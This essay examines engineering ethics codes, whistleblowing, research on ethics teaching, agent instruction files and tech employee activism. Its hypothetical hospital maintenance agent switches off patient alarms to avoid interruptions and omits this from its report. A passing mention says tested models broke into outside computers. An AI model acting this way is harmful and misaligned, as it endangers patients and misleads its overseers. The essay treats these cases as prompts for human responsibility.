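Clause 1.2 of the ACM code (2018), "Avoid harm", defines harm as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. People who cause harm unintentionally must undo or reduce it as far as they can. Computing professionals must also report any sign of a risk that might result in harm. If leaders do nothing about it, "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'". But a careless or mistaken report can itself do harm, so professionals should assess the situation carefully first.

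The first two drafts limited this duty to risks of "serious personal or social harm", but the limit was then dropped. An engineer with a worrying test result therefore doesn't have to show how bad the consequences would be before she reports it. This helps because she often can't determine that from testing a model.

Clause 1.7 requires an engineer to protect trade secrets, client data and other confidential information, except when it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's own rules or the code itself. The exception is wide enough to cover a company that ignores its own safety policy. But even then she should disclose the information only to "appropriate authorities", and should first consider whether this is consistent with the rest of the code.

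Clause 2.5, the only one that mentions machine learning, calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of such systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the people responsible for it must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or else not deploy it. They must also report to the appropriate parties any issue that might result in major risk.

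That last "must" is unusual. The third draft used the word only three times, against 76 uses of "should", according to *ACM Code of Ethics* in Communications of the ACM. The drafters avoided "must" because a person who had to obey two conflicting principles would break the code whatever she did. None of the three uses was in clause 2.5, so the drafters decided late in the process that reporting a major risk deserved the stronger word.

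Nobody can reliably predict all the risks of a frontier model, but in practice a company can comply with the rule about unpredictable systems by releasing the model and watching it closely. This may be good enough for the fraud model, if the agency can quickly restore payments that it stopped by mistake. It would not help with an irreversible catastrophe, because the reassessment would come too late. Moreover, the rule is about deployment, whereas the Claude models that broke into outside computers did so during tests.

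Under clause 3.7, leaders have an added responsibility to look after systems that become part of society's infrastructure. This includes setting fair policies on access and monitoring how society comes to depend on the systems. "Leader" means anyone with influence, educational duties or managerial duties, so a senior researcher counts. Where no appropriate standard of care exists, computing professionals have a duty to see that one is developed. The clause fits AI well because hospitals and government agencies can come to rely on a model gradually, without anyone having decided that it should be infrastructure. As they do, the AI company's responsibilities grow, even if the model stays the same.

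Section 4 of the ACM code covers compliance. Someone who recognises a breach should try to resolve it, by speaking to the people responsible if that is reasonable, and an ACM member should consider reporting it to the society. Under the 1992 code the only penalty was expulsion. ACM can now impose milder ones, but even an expelled member can keep writing software, so the code has to work mostly by persuasion.

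### From a ban on harm to a demand for justification

The first draft of the harm clause was much stricter. It prohibited using computing in ways that harm users, employees, the general public or anyone else with a stake in the system. Taken literally, this would forbid writing software for a missile.

The drafters softened the clause on harm twice. According to Communications of the ACM, they accepted for the second draft that causing harm is sometimes ethical, as in self-defence or a just war, and they listed "unjustified death" rather than death as an example of harm. Some members still objected that the clause was inconsistent with military and police work, where engineers design some systems partly to cause harm. So in the third draft, the drafters required the people responsible for any intended harm to make sure it is ethically justified. The final version also requires them to minimise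 all harm, intended or not.

A case study published with the code gives a good reason for the change. A web hosting company shelters criminals who spread malicious software and ignores every request to stop, so a security team writes a worm to destroy the criminals' services. A flat ban on harm would forbid the worm and so protect the criminals. The drafters think the intended harm can be justified if other approaches have failed and the worm affects only that company's systems. They add that the team should take extra precautions to protect the company's honest customers.

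But the clause no longer rules out any kind of system in advance. Engineers who write targeting software for opposing armies can each decide that their own side's war is just, and no one else has to agree. Donald Gotterbarn, who led the drafting, evidently didn't think the code required engineers to accept such work. Interviewed for Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), he welcomed Google employees' protests against a Pentagon project that might have improved drone strikes. Engineers can claim to be following the code whether they refuse military work or do it.

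### A dangerous result three days before release

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company is testing an agent that will maintain software in hospitals. On Monday she finds that in four of 200 simulated updates, the agent switched off the alarms on patients' monitors because they were interrupting its work. It didn't mention this in its report. Her manager reads her results and decides to release the agent on Thursday as planned, since hospital staff will be supervising it and a fix should be ready in a month. What should she do?

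She should check her facts before going to him, as ACM's clause 1.2 requires. She could repeat the failed runs, save the logs and check that the simulated hospital resembles a real one. Clause 3.10 of the ACM/IEEE-CS code also requires adequate testing. But she can't spend all three days on this, and she doesn't need certainty, because clause 1.04 of the same code covers any actual or potential danger she reasonably believes to be associated with the software.

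All four codes then require her to report the danger, and her manager is the obvious person to start with. In *Software Design Testing*, NSPE's ethics board considered how frank such a report should be. A company had written software for facilities such as nuclear plants and water systems. The software met existing standards, but an engineer knew of draft standards that it might fail. Further tests would take at least six months and cost a great deal. The board decided that he had to recommend the tests and explain why they were needed. The cost and the possible loss of jobs mattered, but they were separate from his technical recommendation. By the same reasoning, the engineer with the hospital agent shouldn't soften her findings because the release is on Thursday.

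She should also look for a solution. In a case about driverless vehicles, NSPE told an engineer to state his safety concerns unambiguously and to explore technical options for reducing the risk. Perhaps the company could block the agent's access to the alarm controls, or delay the hospital version and release the rest. Her manager might accept either more readily than cancelling the launch.

If the release needs her approval, she can't give it, because clause 1.03 of the software engineering code allows her to approve software only if she has a well-founded belief that it is safe. NSPE forbids its members to complete or sign plans that don't conform to engineering standards. If the employer insists, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. This rule works better for bridges than for an AI agent in a hospital, for which there may be no agreed standard. She could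 still rely on ACM's clause 2.6, which makes her own ethical judgement the final guide to whether she works on an assignment. NSPE's *Duty of Government Engineer* cites an older ruling in which the board found that engineers who believe a product is unsafe are justified in refusing to work on it, while recognising that they would probably lose their jobs.

The software engineering code also applies to her manager, who must not ask her to do anything inconsistent with it (clause 5.11) or punish her for expressing ethical concerns (5.12). She should raise a serious violation with him first, unless that would be impossible, counter-productive or dangerous. If he doesn't change his mind, she should go to his superior or to the company's safety committee, because ACM's clause 2.3 recommends using existing channels before breaking any rule. With so little time, she may have to do all of this in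 one afternoon.

Suppose everyone above her agrees with the manager. At this point the codes differ:

| Code | Reporting outside the company | Confidential information |
|---|---|---|
| ACM | May be necessary if leaders don't act | She may disclose evidence of a breach of the law, company rules or the code, but only to appropriate authorities |
| ACM/IEEE-CS | She should disclose the danger to appropriate persons or authorities | She must keep it private only where this is consistent with the law and the public interest |
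| IEEE | She has promised to disclose dangers promptly, but the code does not specify to whom | No specific clause |
| NSPE | If life or property is in danger, she must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority | She must not reveal it without consent, unless the law or the code authorises her to |

The NSPE code's duties to the public and to the employer seem to conflict. One section requires engineers to notify an authority, while another forbids them to disclose confidential information about their employer's technical processes and makes no exception for safety. NSPE's ethics board settled the matter in a case about an engineer who inspected an occupied block of flats. The owner told the engineer in confidence that the electrical and mechanical systems were faulty, and the engineer did not tell the authorities. The board ruled that he should have reported the faults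 because public safety takes precedence over confidentiality.

The board applied the same reasoning to software in NSPE's *Public Health and Safety*. A company that made pollution monitors for power stations wanted a programmer to write code that under-reported pollution at times of peak demand. The board decided that writing this code would be unethical. The programmer should offer to write code without the fault, and if the company used the faulty version and didn't tell government officials, he had to report it himself. The hospital agent is similar in one important way, because the people who depend on it would have a false picture of what it does.

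An NSPE member would therefore have to report the fault to an outside authority. An ACM member has more discretion about blowing the whistle, but clause 2.5 requires her to report a major risk to the appropriate parties, and clause 1.3 requires her to fully disclose a system's limitations and potential problems. The hospitals are surely among the appropriate parties. A hospital that knows about the fault can ask a nurse to check the alarms after each update, and a regulator is unlikely to be able to arrange that by Thursday. So she should press the company to warn its customers. If it refuses, she has a strong case for telling a health regulator or the hospitals herself.

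Confidentiality still limits what she should say. A hospital needs to know what the agent did to the alarms and under what conditions, but not how the company trained it or who its other customers are. Giving the complete test logs to a newspaper would go well beyond what clause 1.7 of the ACM code allows.

A member of the Institution of Civil Engineers would have a somewhat different duty under its rule 6. She must notify her employer or the relevant authority when she has a genuine concern and whistleblowing law protects her. Colleagues who are also members must support her if she reports in good faith. Where whistleblowing law is weak, the rule requires less of her than NSPE's code does, but it also provides for the help that a person who reports a danger needs from those around her.

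### How much risk is too much

The manager might reply that four failures in 200 tests is a small number. If 500 hospitals each run the agent once a week for the four weeks before the fix arrives, that makes 2,000 updates, and at a 2% failure rate the agent would switch off alarms about 40 times. Two hundred tests are too few to measure the rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, which would mean 10 to 100 failures. Most of them might harm nobody, and delaying the updates might leave hospitals open to hackers.

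None of the codes specifies how many silent alarms are too many. In its software case, NSPE's board called how much testing is enough one of the hardest questions engineers face, and left it to their reasonable professional judgement. Many commenters on ACM's drafts wanted precise definitions of "harm" and "public good". The drafters refused, partly because values change and partly because they expect professionals to develop the skill to interpret such terms.

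They were probably right not to set a numerical limit, since no single one would suit both a spreadsheet and a nuclear reactor. But where reasonable people can disagree, the manager usually decides, because the manager has the authority. NSPE has proposed to change this by giving a licensed engineer, or someone with a suitable certificate, the power to approve or reject an AI project's methods. The proposal would create work for NSPE's own members, but it would also give someone with a duty to the public a veto, which the engineer in the example lacks.

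### Whether the whole line of work is wrong

The codes are less helpful to someone who doubts that her company should be building frontier AI at all. ACM's clause 2.9, on security, says that when misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". Clause 6.10 of the software engineering code tells engineers to avoid associating with businesses that conflict with the code. But these clauses don't identify which systems or businesses to avoid. An engineer who thinks that advanced AI will kill everyone could cite clause 2.9 when she resigns, while a colleague who expects it to cure diseases could cite clause 1.1, the duty to contribute to human well-being, as a reason to stay.

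Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei could both accept the ACM code and still disagree about whether safety researchers should leave their jobs, but they would have to argue about the public good, which the code makes paramount. Someone who stays only because her shares have not yet vested would find less support in the code.

### When experts dispute the danger

The hospital agent's fault is in the test logs, where anyone at the company can check it. Many fears about AI cannot be checked that way. TU Delft's *NSPE Verdict* reproduces a ruling on a city engineer whose superiors had ignored her recommendations. The board tied her duty to go to outside authorities to two conditions: she was reasonably certain that the city would do nothing, and in her professional judgement there was "a probable danger" to public health and safety.

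If "probable" means more likely than not, the ruling would excuse an engineer from reporting a 10% chance of human extinction, which seems absurd. It makes more sense to ask whether a danger probably exists than whether it will probably hurt someone. A loose balcony railing is dangerous even though most people who lean on it won't fall. But an engineer who has seen no specific fault and only shares a general fear of superintelligence may not meet even this test. ACM's threshold is lower, since clause 1.2 covers risks that "might" result in harm.

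NSPE's board dealt with disputed dangers more directly in *Professional Responsibility if Appropriate Authority Fails to Act* (2023). A city wanted to save money by taking its drinking water from a local river. A consulting engineer warned that without better treatment, the water could draw lead out of old pipes, and that even short exposure would be dangerous, especially for children. The water commission decided to switch first and build the treatment works later. The engineer objected at a public meeting, wrote to the commissioners and sent his report to the state environment department. The commission dismissed him and his firm. Another consultant then reported that there wasn't enough information to predict how severe any risk would be, and the state approved the switch and allowed five years to improve the treatment.

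The board concluded that he had fulfilled his professional obligation, provided that his warnings had been clear. It said he should consider whether another engineer might reasonably interpret the risk differently. Going further, for example by warning the public, was a personal choice he could make as a citizen, but he should do so only with his employer's full knowledge and agreement. But the board also said that its opinion should not keep an engineer from whistleblowing when public health and safety are at risk.

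There is some sense in this. If engineers had to keep campaigning whenever an authority disagreed with them, mistaken engineers would have to campaign too, and the public would find it harder to know which warnings to take seriously. But the ruling relies on an authority that is competent to judge the danger and free to act on it. It also suits the water engineer better than an engineer at an AI company. He worked for a consulting firm that had given the same warning and was no longer on the project, whereas an engineer at an AI company would want to warn people about her own employer's product, and her employer is unlikely to agree.

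## Whether codes and ethics teaching change what engineers do

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recall in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* that software engineers at the company objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities. By one estimate, the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States alone. The engineers' profession already had a detailed code that required them to disclose such dangers, which raises the question of whether codes or ethics lessons change what engineers do.

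### An experiment with the ACM code

McNamara and his colleagues tested the ACM code on 63 undergraduates in a software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, learned that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

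Everyone then read 11 vignettes describing awkward situations at work and, for each, chose between two courses of action or said they were unsure. Most came from questions that programmers had asked online, on topics such as collecting users' data or being honest with a customer. One resembled the Volkswagen case. The researchers had tested a longer list on nine graduate students and preferred the vignettes the students disagreed about, because people don't need a code to answer easy questions.

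The code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or professionals. This might be because people ignored the code. The researchers could check this only for the students, whose visits to the website they had recorded. The result was the same when they left out two students who had barely looked at the site.

In the Volkswagen vignette, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics (43%) were willing to write software to cheat the emissions test, as were 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38%).

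Afterwards, participants could say whether they had recognised any news stories. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. A gap this large would be unlikely if knowing the story made no difference (p = .013). But the researchers had not randomly chosen who knew the story, and students who follow news about corporate fraud may already care more about fraud. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison with professionals.

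Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI means responsible AI), give some support to the idea that stories work better than rules. They used a language model to write stories about surprising harms that a developer's own product might cause. In one, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it. In a trial with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long looking for possible harms as those who read ordinary ones. The researchers also think developers have become numb to famous scandals, so retelling the Volkswagen story may not be enough. Even when developers think of more harms, they still have to act on them.

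### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

With so few participants, McNamara and colleagues could easily have missed a useful effect. Suppose there are 50 people in each group, and half of those without the code choose the better option. Even if the code does nothing, the percentages in the two groups will typically differ by about 10 points through luck. This typical difference is the standard error:

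√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.10

Researchers usually call a gap significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 20 points here. But if the code's true effect were exactly 20 points, the measured gap would fall below that threshold by chance about half the time. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or about 28 points. A more exact calculation gives 27, because percentages vary slightly less as they move away from 50%.

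| True effect of the code | Chance of finding it with 50 people per group | People needed per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7% | about 1,560 |
| 10 points | 17% | about 390 |
| 20 points | 53% | about 95 |
| 27 points | 80% | about 50 |

The experiment would therefore have reliably detected the code's effect only if the code had raised the share of professionals making the better choice from 50% to about 77%. That is a large effect to expect from a document that people read for a few minutes. The experiment would probably have missed a ten-point improvement, which would still be well worth having because ten more of every 100 engineers whose managers asked them to cheat a test would refuse.

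These figures also make the experiment look more sensitive than it was, because they ignore the number of tests. If a code were useless and researchers tested it on 11 unrelated vignettes, they would still have a 43% chance of at least one "significant" result. McNamara and colleagues properly corrected for this, but a correction also makes real effects harder to detect. Under the strictest correction, the code would have needed an effect of about 33 percentage points to be detected. The widest gap they observed among professionals was 21 points, on a vignette about intellectual property, where 71% of those with the code and 50% of those without it chose the same option.

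The experiment has other limitations. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered, so the experiment measured only what the code added to general encouragement. Participants reported what they would do, and they may act less ethically in practice. On some vignettes, the code had little room to improve the answers. For example, 59 of the 63 students said they would stay late at the office rather than copy company data onto a personal drive.

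The experiment is decent evidence that reading the code does not greatly change people's answers, but it doesn't rule out a small improvement. It is eight years old, and nobody seems to have repeated it on a larger scale, although the researchers published their materials.

Results in other fields are mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. They modeled their own experiment on one of those two, which tested business students. They also cite a study of information systems employees in which codes did little to prevent computer abuse and the employees' tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect. If that is right, codes may have the least effect in large teams, where people can most easily deny responsibility.

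### What engineering students come to care about

Perhaps codes reach engineers too late, and universities have more influence. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech followed 326 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Massachusetts, Smith College and Olin College. She asked how much they cared about improving society, helping people in need, being active in their community and promoting racial understanding. She also asked how important professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology and people's use of machines were to a successful career.

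The students' concern for public welfare fell during their degrees. An earlier paper from the same project, *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010), gives figures for 245 of them. Between the first and third years, the average importance they gave to understanding how people use machines fell from 4.28 to 3.55 on a five-point scale, and the importance they gave to understanding the consequences of technology fell from 4.39 to 3.94. Professional and ethical responsibilities fell only from 4.31 to 4.19, so the students still cared about ethics in general but had become less interested in the people technology affects.

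Cech blames a "culture of disengagement", in which engineers treat social questions as a distraction from real engineering. Students who thought their programme emphasised ethical and social issues kept more of their concern. This fits her explanation, but the students who cared most may have noticed the ethical parts of their courses more. She also didn't compare engineering students with students of history or biology, who may become less idealistic at university too.

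Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, repeated part of the study at four other American universities between 2015 and 2019. They asked almost the same four questions about improving society and helping others, and averaged the answers on a four-point scale:

| Study | First year | Final year |
|---|---|---|
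| Cech, 326 students | 2.94 | 2.74 |
| Howland and colleagues, 278 students | 2.97 | 2.95 |

Cech's students started at about the same level as those in the later study but ended lower. Over the later study, more students also came to reject the idea that an engineer's first duty is to the employer. Howland and colleagues suggest that public arguments about race and politics during those years may have influenced some of the answers. Their participants were volunteers, and most of the 757 who took the first survey did not complete all three. Still, the later study is reason enough to doubt that an engineering degree generally makes people care less.

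*Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern* (Wilson and Bowen, 2025) describes a plan to ask students at five California State University campuses Cech's questions every year from autumn 2025. Many of these students come from poorer families than the students Cech surveyed, so the results should help show how much the decline she found depended on her sample.

### Lessons and later conduct

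For *Learning to prioritize the public good*, Cech and the engineering professor Cynthia Finelli surveyed more than 500 working engineers. According to The Conversation, those who had learned about their duties to the public in engineering classes were 30% more likely than untrained engineers to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and 52% more likely to have taken action. Training at work or through a professional society had comparatively little effect. Nearly a third of the engineers had received no training in these duties from any source.

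This is the most encouraging evidence for ethics teaching, partly because it concerns what people did and not just their opinions. But the engineers reported their own behaviour and were not randomly assigned to classes. An engineer who cares about safety may be more likely to choose a course that covers it, remember the lectures and speak up at work. The percentages are also relative, so if 20 out of 100 untrained engineers had noticed a problem, a 30% increase would mean that 26 out of 100 trained engineers had.

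Howland and colleagues describe mixed results from other studies of how ethics teaching affects students' reasoning. Some courses improved scores on tests of moral reasoning, but in one study neither a full semester of ethics nor a shorter module made a significant difference. Another study followed 450 engineering students for two years. Their moral reasoning improved and they did more voluntary work, but they also became more likely to cheat, so better moral reasoning evidently does not always lead to better conduct.

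Cech told IEEE Spectrum that confining ethics to a single course may be part of the problem, because students see it as separate from real engineering. Some computing departments have therefore put short ethics lessons into their technical courses, so that students learning to train a classifier also discuss whom it might harm. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues evaluated such lessons at Northeastern University in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2023). They reported that students' moral attitudes improved and that students felt more prepared for the ethical side of their careers. These are good signs, but it would take years to find out whether the students behave differently at work.

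Feeling prepared still has some value. Cech and a colleague interviewed more than 60 master's students at a leading American engineering school. Most could see dangers in AI, but many did not feel equipped to respond to them. One asked, "Do YOU know who I'm supposed to go to?" Codes that refer to "appropriate authorities" without saying who they are do little to help this student. A lecturer could provide the missing information in an afternoon by explaining which regulators accept reports, what whistleblowing law protects and whom to call first.

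Work can then undo some of what people have learned. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of 22 software practitioners who put deadlines first said that this interfered with ethical considerations. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that engineers need both knowledge and some way to make their employers listen.

### Losing a membership and losing a licence

A code would have more force if people were penalised for breaking it. ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics has to publicise and interpret the society's code and judge complaints against members. The society can reprimand or expel them. Public examples of ACM punishing a member for harmful software are hard to find, although a private reprimand would not appear in public records.

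A doctor has much more to lose, because if a medical authority takes away her licence, she can no longer practise, whatever her employer thinks of her. Civil engineering has a similar rule. In the United States, a licensed engineer has to approve the plans for many public structures, and a state board can revoke the licence. After two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, two of the engineers responsible for the design lost their licences in Missouri.

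American software engineers came close to a similar system but lost interest. Texas began to license them in 1998, and the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the country's licensing exams, introduced a software engineering exam in 2013. Only 81 people had taken it when the council announced in 2018 that it would drop the exam. The last sitting was in April 2019. Few engineers had reason to take it because most software jobs did not require a licence and many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products.

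ACM opposed licensing in 1999 because it thought that a system designed for civil engineers didn't suit software, and that a licence would give the public false assurance of competence. This objection is even stronger for frontier AI. An examiner can ask how much weight a beam will bear, but no one yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, so no one could set an exam on it.

A licence would be useful even if it didn't guarantee competence, because it would make an engineer who refuses to approve a system harder to replace. Suppose the law required a licensed engineer to approve the hospital agent that switched off alarms. The manager could still look for someone more willing to sign, but each candidate would risk her career by signing. Today he can give the job to anyone, and no such law supports an ACM member who refuses.

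### Whether principles are enough

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt took the comparison with medicine further. Many organisations had published principles for AI that resembled those of medical ethics. He argued that AI development lacked four things that help the principles to work in medicine:

- **A common aim.** Doctors are supposed to put their patients' interests first, whereas AI developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of users.
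- **A professional history.** Doctors have had centuries to work out what a good doctor does.
- **Proven methods.** Medicine has ways of turning principles into decisions about particular cases, such as ethics committees.
- **Accountability.** Doctors who break the rules can face professional and legal penalties.

Mittelstadt also warned that agreement about principles can hide disagreement about what they require. Everyone working on the fraud model could favour fairness, but the agency might take it to mean using the same threshold for every claimant, while the engineer takes it to mean that people who write badly should be no more likely than others to face a false accusation. The model can't satisfy both, and agreeing on fairness doesn't settle which to choose.

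His argument is persuasive within its limits, but it doesn't make codes useless. A code gives people a shared language. It lets an engineer tell her manager "our code requires me to report this risk," which he has to answer, instead of only describing her feelings by saying "I'm uneasy about this." McNamara and colleagues note that codes can also give employees a reason to decline unethical work. Their experiment could not measure this benefit because each participant answered alone, with no manager to persuade or colleagues to consult.

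A code can serve as a shared language only if other people know it. In the same experiment, only 39 of the 105 professionals knew that ACM had a code. An engineer who cites it may have to explain it first, and a manager who has never heard of it can easily dismiss it. The code would carry more weight if her employer had adopted it, preferably with a promise not to punish anyone who relied on it.

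Mittelstadt did not want to abandon professional ethics either. He suggested licensing developers of high-risk AI and giving more attention to the ethics of organisations. The second suggestion seems right, because one engineer can do little about a contract or a release date.

### Writing the rules for a machine

Engineers now write ethical rules for AI agents as well as for each other. Before working on a project, a coding agent usually reads one or more instruction files, which describe how to build and test the program and may also list things the agent must not do. Treude, Baltes and Cheong looked for ethical instructions in 25 projects and picked out six examples in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (2026).

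One file contained the instruction "follow all guidelines for ethical AI", which seems unlikely to change what an agent does. Another file was much more useful. It contained instructions to test for bias and a set of names from several cultures, so that the agent could check whether equally qualified people got different results. An engineer could write a similar test for the fraud model, using pairs of honest claims that differ only in how well they are written.

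Tests like this seem to be rare. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 40,079 instruction files from 8,893 public projects, and checked samples by hand. They found ethics-related instructions in 39.4% of the files, but they counted any instruction that matched one of Australia's eight principles for AI, including ordinary good practice such as keeping passwords out of the code.

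In a sample of the files chosen for close reading, most of the rules protected the people developing the software. About 57% of the samples mentioned developers or others working on the project, and only 20% mentioned users of the finished product or society. The fairness work was mostly translating text and making software accessible to disabled people. Both are worthwhile, but none of the 93 fairness files in the sample dealt with discrimination.

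The files also gave humans less control than they seemed to. In 57 of the 95 files on accountability that the researchers read, developers told the agent to get a person's approval before doing something, but they asked for a person to review the results in only 15. In a few files, developers told the agent to conceal that AI had helped with the work.

If an engineer who writes such a rule is responsible for the outcome, she also has to find out whether the agent followed the instruction and whether the test worked. A colleague could agree to take over this responsibility and would then have to answer for it, but an agent can take over only the work.

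The rule can still be a sensible precaution, especially if she backs it with a control that the agent can't ignore, such as a project setting that rejects any new version that fails the bias test. Gao and colleagues found few controls of this kind, though they may have missed some that developers had written as code. They also point out that nobody has tested whether agents follow the ethical instructions in these files.

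Testing whether an instruction changes behavior would be easier with AI agents than it was with human engineers. McNamara and colleagues paid a company $4,000 to recruit 105 professionals, and would have needed about 780 to detect a ten-point effect reliably. A researcher could give an agent the same task 390 times with an instruction and 390 times without it, and observe its behavior rather than ask what it would do.

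## How employees have acted together against what their companies build

A company can usually replace one engineer who refuses a task, but it would struggle to replace 50 at once. Employees who object to what their company builds therefore often try to act together. Computing professionals have done this for more than 40 years, at first over nuclear war and lately over AI, with mixed results.

### Why a company might listen

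Scarce skills give employees their most obvious leverage. Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) reports that competition for the best AI researchers drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. A company that pays so much to hire people will make an effort to keep them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a military contract will earn a company $30 million in profit, and that losing a researcher costs it $10 million in recruitment and delays. Six hundred employees sign a letter against the contract. If managers expect one in 100 of them to resign over it, keeping the contract would cost $60 million, twice what it earns. If they expect only one in 300, it would cost $20 million, and they will probably keep it. A letter's effect therefore depends largely on how many resignations managers expect, and managers who have ignored three letters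 without losing anyone won't expect many after a fourth.

AI can make each departure cheaper. If AI agents take over enough of the work that losing a researcher costs $3 million, six resignations cost only $18 million. Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, points out that these researchers are working to make themselves obsolete, and that if they succeed, they will lose their leverage before everyone else does. For a while, however, a researcher who directs hundreds of agents may be harder to replace than when she wrote the code herself. Ordinary programmers are already in a weaker position, because a manager looking for people to dismiss has little reason to fear a resignation. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, puts the number of tech workers laid off since 2025 at close to 400,000.

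Employees also know things that outsiders don't, as the engineer with the fraud model does. This knowledge helps them less if the company restricts who can see its test results, or dismisses people who discuss them with outsiders. A bad reputation makes it harder to hire and keep people, which is why Wiblin expects objections from staff to work. But if every rival behaves the same way, a disillusioned researcher has no better company to move to.

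Astral Codex Ten explains that under American law, two employees acting together over working conditions can count as "concerted activity", even without a recognised union, and their company cannot legally dismiss them for it. Employees who strike over a danger to the public may lose this protection unless the danger is also a workplace issue. A danger that would end the world apparently doesn't count as one, because it would not affect working conditions any more than everything else.

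### Missile defence in the 1980s

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of a mailing list started in 1981 by researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory who were worried about nuclear war. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. Opposing it soon became one of the group's main causes.

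CPSR argued that nobody could write software reliable enough to run such a system. The program would have to pick out thousands of warheads from among decoys and aim weapons at them within minutes. Only a nuclear attack would test it realistically, and programmers would have no time to correct mistakes during one. David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned from a Pentagon panel on the project, argued the same. Other computer scientists replied that the software could be much simpler if groups of weapons worked largely independently. Supporters of the plan added that even a defense that let some warheads through might discourage an attack.

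Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility never had more than a few thousand members, and most of them did not work on missile defence, so they couldn't have stopped the programme by going on strike. They relied on their expertise to persuade the public and Congress. Thousands of academic scientists, many of them physicists, went further and pledged to refuse money from the programme.

The government went ahead anyway and spent about $30 billion in ten years. In 1993 the Clinton administration dropped the plan for a shield in space and turned to defences against shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, which explains the decision better than anything CPSR did. But CPSR had brought a technical question about software testing into a national debate. The Electronic Privacy Information Center also grew out of its Washington office and continued after CPSR closed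 in 2013.

### Project Maven and Google's promise about weapons

Google's employees had more direct leverage in 2018, because they objected to something their own employer was doing. Google was supplying some of the technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. In an open letter, employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About 4,000 people signed, a little under 5% of the workforce. The legal scholar Kate Andrias recounts in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that employees also asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to discuss ways of protesting. About a dozen employees resigned.

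In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Pichai then published a set of AI principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The employees had asked for more than this, since Google would still finish the existing contract and continue working with armed forces in other ways. The concession was also fairly cheap. Managers had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, although leaked emails showed that some managers hoped it would lead to much more.

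In February 2025, less than seven years after making the promise, Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and a colleague justified the change by saying that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. Employees could complain, but they couldn't prevent the change, because the promise was only a company policy. Google would have found it harder to withdraw from a binding agreement with a union.

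Maven continued without Google. Other contractors, notably Palantir, expanded the work, and by 2026 the programme was using an Anthropic model, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*.

### Contracts with Israel

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Hundreds of employees at the two companies signed a letter asking them to withdraw. This demand was much harder to meet than the one over Maven, because the contract was far bigger and Israeli officials had said its terms would prevent the companies from shutting off services in response to a boycott.

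The campaign grew after the war in Gaza began in 2023. In April 2024 dozens of employees staged sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees almost at once and about 50 in all, by the organisers' count. Khan (2026) reports in *How Gaza Broke Big Tech’s Campus Pipeline* that Hasan Ibraheem was arrested at the New York sit-in and lost his job. Google kept the contract, denied that it was aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks, and accused the protesters of disrupting other people's work.

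At Microsoft, a group called No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is the company's cloud service) demanded that the company end its contracts with the Israeli military. Its petition attracted more than 1,000 signatures. Microsoft dismissed one of the organisers, Abdo Mohamed, in 2024 after he helped hold a vigil for Palestinians outside its headquarters. It dismissed more employees the next year after protesters interrupted company events and occupied the president's office.

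In August 2025, *The Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and found evidence for parts of the report. In September it cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, noting that its terms of service forbade mass surveillance of civilians. The unit reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

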